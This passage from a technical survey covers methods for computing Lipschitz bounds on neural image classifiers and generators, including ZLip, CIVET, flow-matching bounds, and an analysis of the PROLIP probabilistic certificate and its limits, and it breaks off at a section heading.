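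Sampled slopes are still worth computing alongside an upper bound. If the largest sampled slope is 3 and the upper bound is 4, the bound is at most a third too high, so a better method could lower it only a little. If the upper bound is 4,000, either the bound is very loose or the sampling missed a steep place.

### Choosing a method

The norm usually determines which method to choose, because converting an $\ell_2$ constant for a 784-pixel image into an $\ell_\infty$ constant can multiply it by 28, a larger factor than the difference between most of these methods' bounds.

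| Method | Norm | Region | Practical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | any $\ell_p$ | box | milliseconds on small networks; loose on large regions |
| LipMIP | $\ell_1$, $\ell_\infty$ | any bounded region with flat faces | tens of units |
| Linear bounds (Shi and colleagues) | $\ell_\infty$ | box | six-layer convolutional networks in minutes |
| LipSDP | $\ell_2$ | all inputs | about 25 layers of 60 units in 7 minutes |
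| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | $\ell_2$ | ball | 70 fully connected layers of 120 units in 24 minutes with Acc, 3 seconds with CF |

For boxes and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, linear bounds have replaced Fast-Lip and RecurJac wherever a few seconds of computation per region is acceptable. For $\ell_2$ on fully connected networks, ECLipsE-Gen-Local is better on small balls, while LipSDP may still be better on large ones if the network is small enough. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional networks to future work. Running several methods also makes sense, because the smallest of their valid upper bounds is itself valid.

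A bound is vacuous if it is true but too large to be useful. A local bound larger than the product of the layer norms is worse than the bound available without local analysis. A bound that is the same for every image has lost its local information, and counting the unsettled ReLUs will usually show why. In both cases a smaller region may help. The most direct test is to convert the bound into a certified $\ell_\infty$ radius and compare it with one grey step, $1/255$. If the radius is smaller, the certificate covers no other image that an ordinary 8-bit file can store.

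## Bounding how far the generator moves an image

A bound on the classifier's slope limits how much the scores change per unit of pixel distance. To use it on a latent box, we also need a bound on the pixel distance between images generated from that box. The generator's Lipschitz constant provides one. If the constant is $K$ on the box, two latent vectors at distance $\rho$ produce images at most $K\rho$ apart. $K$ is also the second factor in the product bound on the Lipschitz constant of the classifier composed with the generator.

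Most methods for classifiers don't carry over to generators, because the gap between two class scores is one number, while a generator returns 784 numbers for a handwritten digit and 3,072 for a small colour photograph. Bounding the slope of each pixel separately and adding the results takes hundreds of runs, and the sum can overestimate how fast the whole image changes, because each pixel may change fastest at a different latent vector. Jordan and Dimakis designed ZLip to bound all the pixels in one calculation. Fast-Lip, which uses intervals, was the only other nontrivial method they found that could handle so many outputs on networks of this size.

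### One backward pass for all the pixels

ZLip measures latent distance in $\ell_\infty$ and pixel distance in $\ell_1$. A small latent step $s$ moves the image by about $Js$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian. The absolute value of a number $a$ is the largest value of $ua$ for $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. The total change $\|Js\|_1$ is therefore the largest value of $u^\top Js$ over all lists $u$ of pixel weights between $-1$ and $1$. If no coordinate of $s$ is larger than 1 in size, the worst $s$ matches the signs of $J^\top u$, and the total becomes $\|J^\top u\|_1$. Since a latent box is convex, the largest such value is the Lipschitz constant:

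$$K=\max_{z\in B}\;\max_{u\in[-1,1]^n}\|J_g(z)^\top u\|_1 .$$

The vector-Jacobian product $J^\top u$ is the gradient of the weighted sum of pixels $u\cdot g(z)$ with respect to $z$. Backpropagation computes it in one pass without forming $J$. The result has one entry per latent coordinate, regardless of the number of pixels. ZLip runs this pass on sets instead of numbers.

1. It pushes the latent box forward through the generator as a zonotope, which gives a range for the input of every nonlinear unit.
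2. It turns each range into a range of slopes. For a ReLU this is 1, 0 or $[0,1]$, as in Fast-Lip.
3. It starts the backward pass with the whole box $[-1,1]^n$ of pixel weights, which is a zonotope with one direction per pixel.
4. At each layer it multiplies the zonotope by the transposed weight matrix, which is exact, and by the slope ranges, which adds some error.
5. At the latent layer it bounds the largest $\ell_1$ norm in the final zonotope.

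Each set contains every value the corresponding quantity can take, so the final zonotope contains $J^\top u$ for every latent vector in the box and every choice of weights.

For tanh and sigmoid units, the slope in step 2 is smallest at the point of the range farthest from zero and largest at the point nearest to zero. If the range includes zero, the largest slope is the one at zero itself. (The formula that Jordan and Dimakis print uses the nearer endpoint even then, which gives too small a slope, so an implementation must treat this case separately to be sound.)

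### Fitting the parallelograms

Steps 1 and 4 both need to enclose a two-dimensional shape, such as the graph of a tanh, in a parallelogram with vertical sides. Jordan and Dimakis give one procedure for all such shapes. It takes the shape's convex hull and finds the horizontal position where the vertical gap between the hull's upper and lower edges is largest. This gap is the shortest length that the vertical sides of an enclosing parallelogram can have. The top and bottom sides of the parallelogram that achieves it are parallel lines that touch the hull's upper and lower edges at that position without crossing them. For a ReLU on $[-1,1]$, the hull is a triangle with its largest gap, 0.5, at zero, and the procedure returns the usual parallelogram of slope 0.5.

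In the backward pass, the shape comes from a multiplication. Let $t$ be a backward value and let the unit's slope lie anywhere in $[\alpha,\beta]$. If $M$ is the largest absolute value of $t$, the fit is

$$\text{slope}\times t\;\in\;\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,t+\frac{\beta-\alpha}{2}\,M\,[-1,1].$$

A unit with a known slope adds no error. A ReLU whose slope is unknown maps $t$ to a value within $M/2$ of $t/2$. Shi and colleagues' linear bounds give the same interval when the range of $t$ is symmetric about zero.

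For example, the V-shaped generator $g(z)=(z,|z|)$ is a network with two hidden units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, whose difference is the first pixel and whose sum is the second. A latent step of 1 moves each pixel by 1, so the true constant in ZLip's norms is 2.

For $z$ in $[-1,1]$, both ReLUs are unsettled. With pixel weights $u_1$ and $u_2$, the backward values at the hidden units are $u_1+u_2$ and $-u_1+u_2$, each between $-2$ and $2$. Multiplying by the unknown slopes gives

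$$\tfrac12(u_1+u_2)+\varepsilon_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12(-u_1+u_2)+\varepsilon_2 .$$

The first layer's weights are 1 and $-1$, so the value at the latent coordinate is the difference of these two, $u_1+\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$. This is at most 3, which is ZLip's bound. The same backward pass with boxes instead of zonotopes gives 4, because boxes lose the cancellation of $u_2$. If the latent interval is first split at zero, every slope is known and ZLip returns exactly 2 on each half.

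### The final norm and the Grothendieck problem

The V has one latent coordinate, so its last step is trivial. With more coordinates, finding the largest $\ell_1$ norm in a zonotope $c+E\varepsilon$ is hard. Jordan and Dimakis prove that it equals

$$\max_{v\in[-1,1]^{m+1}}\big\|\,[\,c\;|\;E\,]\,v\,\big\|_1,$$

where $m$ is the number of directions and $[c\,|\,E]$ is the matrix $E$ with the centre added as an extra column. Computing this matrix norm is known as the Grothendieck problem. The maximum lies at a corner of the cube, but there are $2^{m+1}$ corners, and the problem is NP-hard. A semidefinite program can approximate it to within a factor of 1.783, though it may be slow for zonotopes with thousands of directions.

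ZLip uses a linear relaxation instead. If a coordinate $t$ ranges over $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, its absolute value lies on or below the straight line through $(l,|l|)$ and $(u,u)$. Replacing each absolute value with its line gives a linear function, whose maximum over a zonotope has a closed-form expression. The number of operations is proportional to the number of entries in $E$.

For a generator, the starting box of pixel weights is centred on zero, and every backward step keeps the zonotope centred there. So $l=-u$, each line in the relaxation is flat at height $u$, and the bound is the sum of the coordinates' largest absolute values. This bound can be too large. For example, the points $(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2,\ \varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)$ form a diamond in which no point has an $\ell_1$ norm above 2, but the relaxation gives 4 because each coordinate can reach 2. By Khinchine's inequality,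 a standard result on sums with random signs, this step overestimates by at most a factor of $\sqrt{2d}$ for $d$ latent coordinates, which is 6.3 for 20 coordinates and 14 for 100.

### How much movement the bounds allow

Jordan and Dimakis tested ZLip on VAE decoders and GAN generators for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They used latent boxes of half-width 0.05, centred on the encodings of test images for the VAEs and on random latent vectors for the GANs. ZLip took about 0.5 to 10 seconds per box, and Fast-Lip took less than 0.1 seconds.

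They did not convert the constants into pixel changes, but the conversion is simple. Two latent vectors in such a box are at most 0.1 apart, so the total pixel change between their images is at most a tenth of the constant. If a digit's 784 pixels each lie between 0 and 1, as in the VAEs, no two images can differ by more than 784 in total. DCGAN, a convolutional GAN, ends in a tanh layer with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, which doubles the limit to 1,568. The table uses the same output range for the fully connected GAN.

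| Generator | ZLip bound | Fast-Lip bound | Change ZLip allows across the box | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small VAE | 681 | 6,300 | 68 | 784 |
| Digits, convolutional VAE | 875 | 35,800 | 88 | 784 |
| Digits, medium VAE | 2,390 | 1.06 million | 239 | 784 |
| Digits, large VAE | 6,560 | 57.1 million | 656 | 784 |
| Digits, DCGAN | 434,000 | 22.4 million | 43,400 | 1,568 |
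| Digits, fully connected GAN | 15.5 million | 295 million | 1.55 million | 1,568 |
| Photographs, small VAE | 4,070 | 11,300 | 407 | 3,072 |
| Photographs, convolutional VAE | 5,970 | 61,600 | 597 | 3,072 |
| Photographs, DCGAN | 2.11 million | 46.3 million | 211,000 | 6,144 |

ZLip is far tighter than Fast-Lip throughout. The ratio between the two bounds, which Jordan and Dimakis report separately, reached 46,746 for the large digit VAE. (It differs from the quotient of the averages above, probably because they averaged the ratios box by box.)

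ZLip's bounds are still vacuous at this box size for both kinds of GAN. The digit DCGAN's constant allows 28 times the largest possible change between two images, and it limits the movement only for latent vectors less than about 0.0036 apart. The relaxation in the last step is not enough to explain this, since dividing the bound by 14 would still allow a change of about 3,100. It is unclear how much of the rest is looseness, because Jordan and Dimakis did not report sampled slopes for the generators.

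The VAE bounds limit how far the image moves, but probably not enough to certify a label. Around the centre of the small VAE's box, the total absolute change in the pixels is at most $0.05\times681\approx34$. No pixel changes by more than 1, so the sum of the squared changes is also at most 34 and the $\ell_2$ distance is at most 5.8. For the certificate to cover the box, a classifier with constant $L$ would need a margin of $\sqrt2\times5.8\,L$, or about $8.3\,L$. The robust digit classifier in Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments had a bound of 60 on balls of radius one half, and even with that constant it would need a margin of about 500.

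The forward zonotope from step 1 already gives a range for every pixel over the whole box, and the widths of these ranges bound how far the image can move. Once the ranges are clipped to valid pixel values, this bound never exceeds the largest change that valid pixel values allow, so it is better than the Lipschitz bound for the GANs. A Lipschitz constant is worth computing when the bound must also shrink as two latent vectors get closer.

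The forward zonotope also accounts for most of ZLip's advantage on large decoders. On the large digit VAE with boxes of half-width 0.1, replacing zonotopes with intervals in the backward pass made the bound 27 times larger on average. Replacing them in the forward pass made it 1,358 times larger, and replacing them in both passes made it 26,018 times larger. Wide forward ranges leave more ReLUs unsettled, and each unsettled ReLU adds error in the backward pass.

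ZLip's bounds were close to the best available values on a network with two inputs and six hidden layers of 100 units, which was small enough for the solver LipMIP to handle. ZLip's average bound was 298 against LipMIP's 262 on boxes of half-width 0.01, and 617 against 455 at 0.1. LipMIP ran up to 100 times faster when it started from ZLip's ranges. ZLip's bounds are looser on larger classifiers. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 100 units, its local bound was 93,400, six times the global bound from LipSDP, although ZLip took one second and LipSDP took four minutes.

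Adding latent coordinates tends to loosen these bounds even if the box is narrow. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) compares a GAN that imitates a vehicle's camera with a similar generator without random inputs. The GAN had only two random coordinates, each limited to $\pm0.08$, but they altered background regions irrelevant to steering or braking. The computed sets of states that the controlled systems might reach were 2 to 637 times as large with the GAN as with the other generator.

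### Training generators for smaller bounds

The generators in ZLip's tests were trained in the ordinary way, but other training methods can reduce both the true Lipschitz constant and the looseness of the bound. VAEs already get some of this effect. Their encoders add noise to the latent vector, so a decoder whose output changes quickly with that vector reconstructs images badly. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021) confirms on fully connected networks that raising the encoder's noise acts as a soft limit on the decoder's Lipschitz constant. This may be one reason the VAE bounds above are so much smaller than the GAN bounds.

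A stronger approach penalises the constant directly. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a decoder that reconstructs CIFAR-10 images from radio signals. The latent vector is the transmitted signal, and the latent region contains the distortions the radio channel may cause. Adding the product of the layer norms to the training loss reduced that product from 215.6 to 25.5 for the largest decoder. The certified mean error per pixel fell from above 1, which is vacuous for pixels between 0 and 1, to 0.08.

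Le and colleagues also tightened their bounds by describing the latent region more accurately. An error in estimating the signal's phase rotates all the latent coordinates by the same angle, but a latent box lets each coordinate vary independently. They added the rotation to the network as a linear layer with two inputs and bounded those inputs instead of the latent coordinates. This reduced the median certified error of the large decoder from 0.46 to 0.27. With phase errors of up to 10 degrees, they certified 192 cases as safe, compared with 19 using the box. In tests with real radios, the largest error they observed was 0.082, below the certified limit of 0.128.

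*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) trains the encoder and decoder together to withstand alterations to the input image. Its method, CIVET, minimises the decoder's worst error over boxes in the latent space, but does not bound a Lipschitz constant.

1. Interval arithmetic through the encoder gives a range for the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each latent coordinate, covering every permitted alteration of the image.
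2. CIVET widens the range of each mean by a multiple of the largest $\sigma$, until the box contains at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of every latent distribution the encoder might return.
3. Interval arithmetic through the decoder bounds the reconstruction error over the box.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a weighted sum of this bound for $\delta$ of 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05.

The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. For any permitted alteration, a random latent vector falls in the box with probability at least $1-\delta$, and when it does, the error is no larger than the bound. The boxes are wide even for an unaltered image. With 32 latent coordinates and $\delta=0.05$, they must extend about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean in each direction.

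The next table shows mean squared errors for convolutional VAEs, with certified errors for $\delta=0.05$. PGD is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images but doesn't use bounds.

| Data and largest pixel change | Training | Error on unaltered images | Certified error | Error under the stronger of two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1426 | 0.0873 |
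| Digits, 0.1 | PGD | 0.0025 | 0.0648 | 0.0102 |
| Digits, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 0.0078 |
| Photographs, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.2098 | 0.0801 |
| Photographs, 8/255 | PGD | 0.0043 | 0.0760 | 0.0173 |
| Photographs, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 | 0.0124 |

Adversarial training made the digit VAE nearly as resistant to these attacks as CIVET did, but its certified error was six times its attack error. The two errors are close for CIVET, which suggests that its main benefit on digits is to make the network easier to bound. On photographs, CIVET increased the ordinary error by 50%, and training took 296 minutes instead of 45.

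Xu and colleagues also compared CIVET with VAEs whose architecture limits their Lipschitz constant. CIVET had lower certified errors in three of four settings. The Lipschitz VAE did slightly better on digits with pixel changes of up to 0.3, where its error was 0.0486 and CIVET's was 0.0507.

A small constant can also be misleading, because a decoder can achieve it by having the encodings spread over a larger region of the latent space. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) reports that the encoders of Lipschitz-constrained VAEs scatter images widely, whereas a standard VAE's encodings stay close to the prior. Many vectors drawn from the prior are then unlike those the decoder was trained on. The distances between encodings should be checked before crediting a smaller constant to a smoother decoder, since there is no improvement if those distances grew by the same factor as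 the constant fell.

### Diffusion and flow generators

Many current image generators start from random noise and pass it through the same network many times. In flow matching, the network returns a velocity $v$, and each of $n$ steps replaces the current image $x$ with $x+v(x,t)/n$, where $t$ is the time along the path. If $v$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ in $x$, each step has a constant of at most $1+L/n$. Multiplying the steps together, the constant of the whole generator is at most

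$$\Big(1+\frac{L}{n}\Big)^n\le e^L .$$

For $L=5$ this is 6 with one step and 135 with 128 steps. *Cumulative Marginal Matching for One-Step Diffusion* (Regmi and Li, 2026) proposes a way to train generators that need only one or a few steps, instead of the hundreds that high-quality images typically require. Such generators may be easier to certify, but they could have a larger $L$.

For diffusion samplers, *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) likewise multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the steps. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that this product may explode over many steps unless each factor is at most 1. It also notes that some layers in common diffusion networks are not Lipschitz over their whole domain, so a finite bound may require restricting the domain first.

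The product is often too pessimistic because it treats contraction like expansion. The velocity $v(x)=-5x$ has $L=5$, which gives a bound of $e^5\approx148$, but the flow actually shrinks all distances by that factor. Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, replaces $L$ with the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the velocity's Jacobian, which is negative when the flow contracts in every direction. If $\theta_t$ bounds this eigenvalue everywhere at time $t$, the constant of the whole flow is at most

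$$\exp\Big(\int_0^1\theta_t\,dt\Big).$$

For an ideal flow and a broad class of smooth data distributions, he proves that this quantity has a limit independent of the number of pixels.

The class excludes data on a lower-dimensional manifold, the case of interest here. Stéphanovitch's example is data spread evenly over a sphere. Near the end of the flow, the eigenvalue is very large at the sphere's centre but much smaller close to the surface, where nearly all the samples are. A useful bound would have to be restricted to the region that samples pass through. He leaves open how to find such a bound and whether trained networks are as regular as the ideal flow.

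No trained diffusion or flow-matching image generator appears to have a certified numerical Lipschitz bound. Giacomarra and colleagues verified small diffusion models that plan paths, but computed output ranges, not Lipschitz constants. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the organisers' report on the contest, describes generative networks as neglected in robustness assessment. The contest's benchmark for them joins a GAN with five inputs to a second network that estimates the distance to the vehicle in the generated image.

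## Assembling a probabilistic certificate from latent boxes

A Lipschitz bound for one latent box covers only the images generated from that box, but a user usually wants to know how the classifier behaves on everything the generator produces. PROLIP, which Mangal and colleagues presented in November 2020, is a step toward that broader guarantee. It returns a Lipschitz bound and a probability for each latent box, and an outer search is supposed to add up the probabilities until the total is close to 1. The calculation for a single box is sound and fairly simple. The search is only sketched, and arithmetic shows that, as published, it can prove almost nothing useful about a generator with 100 latent coordinates.

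### Probabilistic Lipschitzness

Let $D$ be the distribution of the images $g(z)$ when $z$ is a random draw from the prior. The classifier $f$ is probabilistically Lipschitz, with constants $k$, $r$ and $\varepsilon$, if

$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\Big(\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le k\,\|x-x'\|\;\Big|\;\|x-x'\|\le r\Big)\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

Given that two images drawn independently from the generator lie within distance $r$ of each other, the probability is at least $1-\varepsilon$ that their scores differ by at most $k$ times the distance between them. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, at most one such pair in a hundred may break the bound.

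Mangal and colleagues note that setting $\varepsilon=0$ and removing the limit on distance recovers the ordinary Lipschitz property. Strictly, this covers only images that the generator $g$ can produce, so it bounds the on-manifold constant of the whole image set, not the global constant.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) introduced the property in *Robustness of Neural Networks* and called it probabilistic robustness. They intended it for non-malicious settings, where they argued that a failure on an input that almost never occurs may be acceptable. An attacker, however, can deliberately search for the rare bad pairs.

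The 2019 paper also proposed an algorithm.

1. Join two copies of $f$ into one network that takes a pair of images, as in Boetius and Leue's construction.
2. Starting from the condition that a pair breaks the Lipschitz inequality, work backwards through the layers to find a set of polyhedra, regions with flat faces, that together contain every such pair.
3. Sample pairs from each polyhedron, discard those more than $r$ apart, and check the inequality directly on the rest. Weight the results by how likely $D$ is to produce each pair.
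4. Add up the estimated probabilities of failure and compare the total with $\varepsilon$.

Nobody seems to have implemented the algorithm. Mangal (2020), in *Reasoning About Programs in Statistically Modeled First-Order Environments*, calls it impractical because the description of the bad pairs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions and the sampling is complex. The algorithm also gives only a statistical estimate. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, had suggested that such properties would need both sampling and symbolic reasoning. PROLIP drops the sampling, so its results are certain.

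### What PROLIP computes for one latent box

PROLIP takes a generator $g$, a classifier $f$ and a latent box $B$, and proceeds as follows.

1. It gives every variable an unlimited range, then restricts $z$ to $B$.
2. It pushes $B$ through $g$ with interval arithmetic. The result is an image box $X$.
3. It sets the starting Jacobian to the identity matrix, which is the derivative of the pixels with respect to themselves.
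4. It pushes $X$ and this matrix through $f$ together, using interval Jacobians of the Fast-Lip kind.
5. It checks that the resulting Jacobian is the derivative with respect to the input of $f$. If so, it takes the norm as Fast-Lip does, which gives the bound $k_U$. If not, it sets $k_U$ to infinity.
6. It computes the length $d$ of the diagonal of $X$, which is the largest distance between two images in $X$.
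7. It computes $v=P(B)^2$, the probability that two independent latent vectors both fall in $B$.
8. It returns $k_U$, $d$ and $v$.

The soundness theorem states that for two independent draws $z$ and $z'$ from the prior,

$$\Pr\Big(z,z'\in B\ \text{ and }\ \|f(g(z))-f(g(z'))\|\le k_U\|g(z)-g(z')\|\Big)\ge v .$$

If both latent vectors lie in $B$, both images lie in $X$. Since $X$ is convex and $k_U$ bounds the Jacobian norm throughout it, the Lipschitz inequality holds for the pair. The latent vectors are drawn independently, so the probability that both lie in $B$ is $P(B)^2$. The two sides are equal because the inequality always holds when both vectors lie in $B$.

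Mangal and colleagues prove the theorem for networks made of linear steps and if-then branches, which can express ReLUs, max-pooling and convolutions. Their generators end in a tanh, which these steps cannot express. The theorem still holds for them because tanh is increasing, so it maps the ends of an interval to the ends of the correct output interval.

Dividing the latent space into boxes has two advantages. It works whatever the network's structure, whereas earlier tools for probabilistic programs analysed each path through the program separately, and a neural network has far too many on/off patterns for that. The Gaussian mass of a box is also easy to compute, while that of a general convex body is hard to compute without randomised algorithms.

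They warn that analysing $g$ with a shape other than a box could make the probability mass much harder to compute. This applies only if the latent region itself is not a box. A latent box can go through the generator as a zonotope, and the box's mass stays the same.

For the V-shaped generator $g(z)=(z,|z|)$ and its classifier from earlier sections, with a standard normal prior on $z$, PROLIP returns the following.

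| Latent box | Image box | $k_U$ | $d$ | $P(B)$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1,-0.5]$ | $[-1,-0.5]\times[0.5,1]$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.150 | 0.022 |
| $[0.5,1]$ | $[0.5,1]\times[0.5,1]$ | 14.9 | 0.71 | 0.150 | 0.022 |

Each box holds 15% of the latent vectors but only 2.2% of the pairs.

### The search over boxes

The search takes target values of $k$, $r$ and $\varepsilon$, and a limit on the number of calls to PROLIP. It starts two counters at zero. One, here called $p_{\text{close}}$, adds up pairs known to be close, and the other, $p_{\text{good}}$, adds up those also known to satisfy the Lipschitz bound.

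1. A component called the agent picks a latent box.
2. PROLIP returns $k_U$, $d$ and $v$ for the box, and the agent updates its internal state with them.
3. If $d\le r$, every pair from the box is close, so the search adds $v$ to $p_{\text{close}}$.
4. If $k_U\le k$ as well, it also adds $v$ to $p_{\text{good}}$.

The search reports a proof once $p_{\text{good}}$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$ and gives up when it runs out of calls.

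Mangal and colleagues leave the agent unspecified and call its design an open problem. A good box has a large mass and passes both tests, but one can't tell in advance which boxes will pass. The boxes must also not overlap. An agent that kept picking the same good box would count the same pairs repeatedly and eventually certify a false statement. The paper mentions partitioning the latent space, which would prevent this, but the sketch includes no check for overlap.

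The stopping rule is sound because the probability in the definition is the mass of the good close pairs divided by the mass of all close pairs. The divisor is at most 1, so this probability is at least $p_{\text{good}}$. But the rule is much too strict, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge. If only 20% of pairs are close, $p_{\text{good}}$ cannot exceed 0.2, so a search with $\varepsilon=0.1$ must fail even if every close pair satisfies the bound.

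They therefore describe a third counter for the ratio $p_{\text{good}}/p_{\text{close}}$. The printed algorithm mistakenly divides this counter by $p_{\text{close}}$, so the counter would stay at zero, and the stopping rule never uses it.

### Results on digits and photographs

Mangal and colleagues tested PROLIP, without the search, on three pairs of networks, each made up of a generator and a classifier. Each generator was a GAN with 100 latent coordinates and five transposed convolution layers. One pair used handwritten digits (MNIST) and a classifier with three fully connected layers. The other two used small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), one with a small classifier and one with a classifier of seven convolution layers. For each pair, they drew five random latent vectors and put boxes of half-width 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 around each vector.

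| Classifier | Bound at half-width 0.00001 | Bound at 0.001 and at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10.7 to 17.5 | 115.4 |
| Photographs, small | 181,400 to 325,200 | 421,800 |
| Photographs, large | $5.3\times10^{14}$ to $6.7\times10^{14}$ | $8.07\times10^{14}$ |

At the two larger sizes, all five centres gave the same bound to four digits. Mangal and colleagues explain that the image box had already grown to fill the classifier's whole input space, so the local bound had become a global one. This happened even though two latent vectors in a box of half-width 0.001 differ by at most 0.002 in each coordinate, while the coordinates typically vary by about 1. The interval bounds on the generator grew so fast from layer to layer that this small box appeared to produce every possible image.

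At the smallest size, the digit bound was 7 to 11 times smaller than the global one. For the large photograph classifier, shrinking the latent box a hundredfold from the middle size lowered the bound by only 17% to 34%. The image box may still have been wide, or the classifier's interval Jacobian may have been loose even on a narrow box. Running PROLIP on a latent box of width zero would distinguish these explanations, because every ReLU would then have a definite slope, except any whose input is exactly zero. Reporting the diagonals $d$ would also help.

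The larger constants are useless for certifying labels. With a generous margin of 10, the certified $\ell_2$ radius is 0.06 for a constant of 115.4, 0.00002 for the small photograph classifier, and about $10^{-14}$ for the large one. The last radius is far below the rounding error of a pixel near 1 stored in single precision.

PROLIP took longer on larger boxes for the digits and the small photograph classifier, probably because more ReLUs could be either active or inactive within those boxes. For the large classifier, convolutions took up most of the running time. The implementation wrote out each convolution as a full matrix, the largest of which was 131,072 by 131,072. Its 17 billion entries, most of them zero, would take up about 69 gigabytes in single precision. Mangal and colleagues suggest using sparse matrices and graphics processors, which would make PROLIP faster but would not tighten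 its bounds.

### How little mass the boxes hold

The paper does not report the masses of the boxes in these experiments, but they follow from the product formula for Gaussian priors. A centred box of half-width $h$ in $n$ latent dimensions has mass $(2\Phi(h)-1)^n$. The values in the next table are calculated from this formula and are not published results.

| Latent coordinates | Mass of a centred box of half-width 0.1 | Half-width that holds half the mass |
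|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 5 | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 1.52 |
| 20 | $10^{-22}$ | 2.12 |
| 100 | $10^{-110}$ | 2.70 |

With 100 coordinates, even the largest boxes in the experiments have a mass of at most about $10^{-110}$. Most have a mass smaller by a further factor of around $10^{22}$, because their centres were random draws, which lie about 10 from the origin. For half-widths of 0.001 and below, the mass of the pairs is too small to represent in double precision, so a program that did not use logarithms would return zero.

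A single centred box must have a half-width of about 2.7 to contain half the probability mass, which is 2,700 times the half-width at which the digit bound had already reached the global bound.

Using many boxes does not solve the problem, because a pair counts only if both of its images come from the same box. Suppose $N$ disjoint boxes of equal mass cover the whole latent space. Each has mass $1/N$, so a pair falls into any given box with probability $1/N^2$ and into some shared box with probability $1/N$. Dividing the space into more boxes therefore covers fewer pairs.

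A similar limit holds for boxes of unequal mass. If their masses are $p_1,p_2,\dots$, then

$$\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\;\max_i p_i\,\sum_i p_i\;\le\;\max_i p_i .$$

The total mass of the pairs that share a box is therefore at most the mass of the largest box. With boxes of half-width 0.1 and 100 latent coordinates, the search can cover at most about $10^{-110}$ of all pairs, however many boxes it uses. Mangal proposes training the agent by reinforcement learning, or analysing the two networks to guide the search. Neither can overcome this limit, because it applies to every set of disjoint boxes.

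The published stopping rule requires $p_{\text{good}}$ to reach $1-\varepsilon$, and by the same inequality this means a single box must hold at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the mass. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 100 coordinates, a centred box needs a half-width of about 3.3. For the digit generator, the image of this box would fill the pixel space, where values run from $-1$ to 1, and its diagonal would be $2\sqrt{784}=56$. The search could then succeed only if $k$ is at least 115.4 and $r$ is at least 56. No two digit images are more than 56 apart, so this proof would establish nothing beyond the global bound.

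The V-shaped example has the same difficulty with a single latent coordinate. Its classifier has an on-manifold constant of 1, so every pair satisfies the bound with $k=1$. If $r$ is unlimited, every pair also counts as close. With interval arithmetic, one box can cover all $z$ below 0.1, and boxes of width 0.1 can cover the rest, but the pairs that share a box have a total mass of only about 0.30. With zonotopes, each arm of the V needs one box, and the total rises to 0.5. The other half consists of pairs with one image on each arm, which cannot be covered by tightening the enclosure for a single arm.

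### Conditioning on closeness

The calculation so far has counted all pairs, but the definition concerns only pairs within distance $r$. Counting only those pairs should help, since similar images often come from nearby latent vectors and are more likely to share a box. But the test $d\le r$ removes most of this benefit, because it forces each box to be smaller than the region in which close partners can lie.

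To see how much is lost, suppose that the images are simply the latent vectors, and that $r$ is so small that the prior hardly varies over that distance. A close partner of a given image is then uniformly distributed in a ball of radius $r$. A box with a diagonal of at most $r$ fits inside that ball, and the partner falls in the box with probability equal to the ratio of their volumes. This probability is at most 1/2 with one latent coordinate, 0.3% with five, about $4\times10^{-12}$ with 20, and about $4\times10^{-61}$ with 100. Conditioning is still a vast improvement on $10^{-110}$, but the search would cover practically none of the close pairs.

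The ratio $p_{\text{good}}/p_{\text{close}}$ is not a sound lower bound on the probability that a close pair satisfies the Lipschitz bound. Its denominator should be the true mass of the close pairs, but $p_{\text{close}}$ is only a lower bound on that mass, which can make the ratio too large. Suppose 20% of all pairs are close and half of them break the Lipschitz bound, so the true conditional probability is 0.5. If the first box passes both tests and has a pair mass of 0.01, both counters equal 0.01 and the ratio is 1. Stopping the search there would wrongly certify that every close pair satisfies the bound.

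A sound ratio needs an upper bound on the mass of the close pairs. In this example, if at most 20% of pairs are known to be close, the bound is $0.01/0.2=0.05$, which is valid but weak. One could get such an upper bound by proving, for many pairs of latent boxes, that the images of one box are more than $r$ away from the images of the other. Enclosing each box's images in a set proves this if the smallest distance between the two sets exceeds $r$.

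Counting the possible failures would allow larger boxes. Let $c$ be a lower bound on the mass of the close pairs, and $b$ an upper bound on the mass of the close pairs that do not share a certified box. Every failure is among the latter, so

$$\Pr(\text{Lipschitz bound holds}\mid\text{close})\;\ge\;1-\frac{b}{c}.$$

Here the denominator does need a lower bound. A certified box may be much wider than $r$, because PROLIP's Lipschitz bound holds for all pairs in the box, not just close ones. In the simple case where each image is its own latent vector, suppose close means within $r$ in every coordinate and each box is 100 times as wide as $r$. With 20 coordinates, about 90% of close pairs then share a box, and with 100, about 61% do. But PROLIP's bounds become global on wide boxes, and real generators may map distant latent vectors to nearly the same image. Bounding $b$ would require ruling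 this out for most pairs of boxes.

### Possible repairs

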